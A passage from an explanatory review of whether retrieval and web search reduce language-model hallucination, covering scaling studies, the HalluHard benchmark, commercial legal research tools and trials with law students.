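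The quality of the datastore also matters. Llama scored 59.1% on SimpleQA with a public copy of Wikipedia from June 2025 and 69.0% with a copy from the same month that Fang and colleagues extracted themselves. The public copy was often missing tables, bullet points and the boxes of key facts beside an article. The score reached 85.2% when they added the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA's creators had listed as sources. Retrieval results may therefore depend on how well the documents were prepared and whether the researchers knew in advance where the answers were.

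### Why the pattern by size reverses

Singh and colleagues studied much smaller models, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained these models on up to 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the datastore, which they drew either from the training text or from text the model hadn't seen. Their main measure was gold-answer perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability.

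They found that small datastores gave most of the benefit. With one datastore token per model parameter, or 3 billion tokens for the largest model, the median gain was 91% of the largest they observed. Increasing the datastore up to twentyfold added little. They couldn't determine from their fitted formula how small a datastore could be before the benefit disappeared.

For the models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving text from their own training data preserved 72–92% of the gain from retrieving new text. Most of the benefit thus came from showing the models information again, since a model can need a text to answer a question even after training on it. Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on MMLU and Math-500, where a datastore limited to about as much text as the model had trained on worked nearly as well as the full one.

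To describe how the benefit depends on the model, Singh and colleagues fitted this formula:

gain = K × (N / 10⁹)^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × ln(1 + ηR / 10⁹)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of datastore tokens. The other letters are constants fitted separately to each benchmark. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more. If ζ is positive, models with less training for their size gain more.

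Both constants were positive on seven of nine benchmarks when measured by perplexity. But when Singh and colleagues fitted the formula to error rates on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, both constants were negative on all six. Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most in small, lightly trained models, but it improved accuracy most in larger models with more training.

Both can happen because perplexity looks at the right answer alone, while accuracy depends on whether it beats the alternatives. Suppose a question has two options, and retrieval changes their probabilities as follows:

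| Model | Right option | Wrong option | Right option's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no passage | 0.02 | 0.03 | 40% |
| Small, with passage | 0.10 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Large, no passage | 0.20 | 0.25 | 44% |
| Large, with passage | 0.30 | 0.15 | 67% |

The small model's probability for the right option rises fivefold, but it still chooses the wrong one. The large model's probability rises by only half, and its answer becomes correct. A plausible explanation is that a passage about bridges makes every bridge-related option more likely for a weak model, while a stronger model can work out which option the passage supports. Singh and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but they found that the reversal appears as soon as the measure includes the competing options, before the model picks one.

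This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' results, in which the gain in MMLU accuracy fell from 11.9 points for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest. However, their smallest model was twice the size of Singh and colleagues' largest. Retrieval may help accuracy most in models of intermediate size, which are large enough to use a retrieved passage but too small to answer most questions without one. The two experiments used different tests and retrievers, so confirming this would require a single experiment across the whole range of model sizes.

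Singh and colleagues estimate that embedding the documents took about 12 times as much computation as training for the 30-million-parameter model, whose largest datastore held 0.6 billion tokens, and 24% as much for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose datastore held 20 billion. For the larger model, answering a million questions with retrieval would add computation equal to 2.2% of the training run. At that rate, retrieval would use more computation than training did after about 45 million questions, which a popular chatbot could receive in a day. A training-compute multiplier is therefore a poor guide to the computation needed to run such a service.

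### Web search switched on and off

The models in both of these studies are far from commercial chatbots. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested two commercial models with and without web search. In the benchmark's three-turn conversations, the model must cite a source for each factual claim. A judging program looks up the source and reads it. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains an invented package or function. The table gives hallucination rates in percent:

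| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

On average, search halved Opus's rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The two increases, for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus on programming, are small enough to be due to chance. The largest improvements were in research and medicine, where models without search got most of their cited claims wrong.

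Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at making models report real ones accurately. On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. For GPT-5.2, the share fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported, compared with 73.8% without search. One reason is that the models couldn't open the PDFs they found links to, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A better document reader could remove some of the remaining errors without any change to the model.

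The test favours search in that a model without it has to recall references from memory, and a true statement with a wrong reference counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rates without search therefore don't show how often the models would be wrong if they could answer without citations. The rates also exclude claims without citations and refusals to answer, so they can't show whether a model improved by saying less.

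Fan and colleagues didn't include an extra-compute arm, but they did vary reasoning effort on the legal questions without search. GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium, its default, and 25.7% at high. Moving from medium to high effort helped it more than search did, but its rate didn't fall steadily as effort increased. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level, while search lowered it to 33.0%. Whether extra money is better spent on reasoning or search may depend on the model as well as the question.

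Short factual questions can no longer measure much of this difference. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 Thinking with web search. About 3% of the benchmark's reference answers may be wrong, so little room remains for improvement.

The model's skill in using search also matters. On real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found major factual errors in 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's, both with browsing on. The gap could come from better searching, closer reading or more knowledge in the weights. The comparison had no arm without browsing, so we can't tell how much search helped either model.

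GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 have since had several successors. It is hard to predict whether newer models gain more or less from web access, because better searching and reading could increase the benefit while greater knowledge could reduce it.

### Commercial tools for legal research

Legal research is a natural market for grounded systems, because lawyers need real cases and face penalties for citing invented ones. By 2024, LexisNexis was promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the LexisNexis product and two from Thomson Reuters on 202 legal questions registered publicly in advance. Researchers with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something, and as incomplete if it didn't address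 the question or lacked proper citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

When Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer, it was wrong more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI, although the two are equally reliable by the usual headline figure. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its in-house lawyers and failed to give a complete answer to most questions.

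GPT-4, answering without retrieval, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But when Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, neither Westlaw nor Ask Practical Law AI was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The evidence that retrieval improved those two tools' answers is therefore weak.

The comparison has two other problems. GPT-4's prompt included the instruction "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which discouraged it from declining to answer. The products also differed from GPT-4 in ways other than retrieval. Westlaw's product appeared to use a GPT-4 model, but with its own prompts and processing. Its answers also left more room for error because they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

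Magesh and colleagues give examples of errors that a link to a real case can't prevent. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* for a finding that a restriction on running a grocery store could be unenforceable. The case exists, but the appeal court had reversed that finding. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" standard for abortion law as current after the Supreme Court had overruled it. A search for similar text can return a superseded ruling because its wording still matches the question.

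These results describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test and said its promise was "not perfection". Fan and colleagues reused some of the same legal questions and still found that about a third of the cited claims failed with search turned on. They counted claims, whereas Magesh and colleagues counted answers, so comparing their rates can't show how much the technology improved.

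### Trials with law students

A tool's error rate doesn't show whether people do better work with it. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first randomised trial of these technologies in legal work. It compared Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, with o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI. According to the Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), a law school magazine, 127 students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, assigned at random.

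Both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports gains of roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview, a reasoning model, and 8% to 15% with Vincent, a retrieval tool. Work done with o1-preview had better legal analysis but contained 11 hallucinations in total, compared with three in work done with Vincent.

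The difference in hallucinations is suggestive but rests on 14 errors. If both tools were equally likely to produce each error, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Evidence that either tool made the students' work more accurate was mixed, except for o1-preview on the task that supplied a single document to analyse. That result fits the idea that reliable documents and strong reasoning work well together, since the student had already done the retrieval.

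The main limitation for this comparison is that the tools differed in more than retrieval. Vincent used a different model and wrote some prompts automatically, so we can't isolate the effect of retrieval from its results. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining retrieval with a reasoning model could bring still larger gains, but their trial didn't test that combination. Law firms and the two universities funded the trial, and the tools' makers provided free access.

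Schwarcz has since worked on a trial with about 100 law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that early use didn't reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that, in what appears to be the same trial, students who had used AI early did better later even without it. These results ease the worry that people who use such tools learn less. But the trial compared using AI with not using it, so it doesn't show whether retrieval is worth a law firm's money.

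### The experiments still missing

None of these experiments includes the fourth arm. Fang and colleagues used agreement between a model's answers only to choose an answer, never to withhold one. They could have recorded the share of votes for each winning answer and had the model decline to answer when that share was low. This would have tested self-assessment on top of retrieval with almost no extra work.

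The best-controlled experiments also use models far less capable than the leading ones. Researchers outside the large companies can switch a commercial model's search on and off, but they can't see its training data, so they can't tell whether a retrieved page was new to the model or remove test questions from both the training data and the pages it searches. The developers could run the full comparison, and they know what each answer costs them. Outsiders could at least publish the price and delay of each setup they test, which would let buyers compare search with longer reasoning at the same budget.

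A trial with users would give everyone the same model and randomly assign retrieval, self-assessment, both or neither. It would need to record what people did with the answers, including how long they spent checking them and which errors reached the finished work. It could then show whether seeing a source leads people to check answers more or only to trust them more.

Most of these tests also assume that the right document is there to find. Experimenters could run all four arms on the Tarnbury question with the county record, without it, with an outdated version, and with only a leaflet that gives the wrong year. Retrieval alone might do worse than the plain model when the leaflet is the only source, and self-assessment could help most there. The missing facts should be real, because Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers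 than about obscure real ones. A test built on invented subjects would therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.
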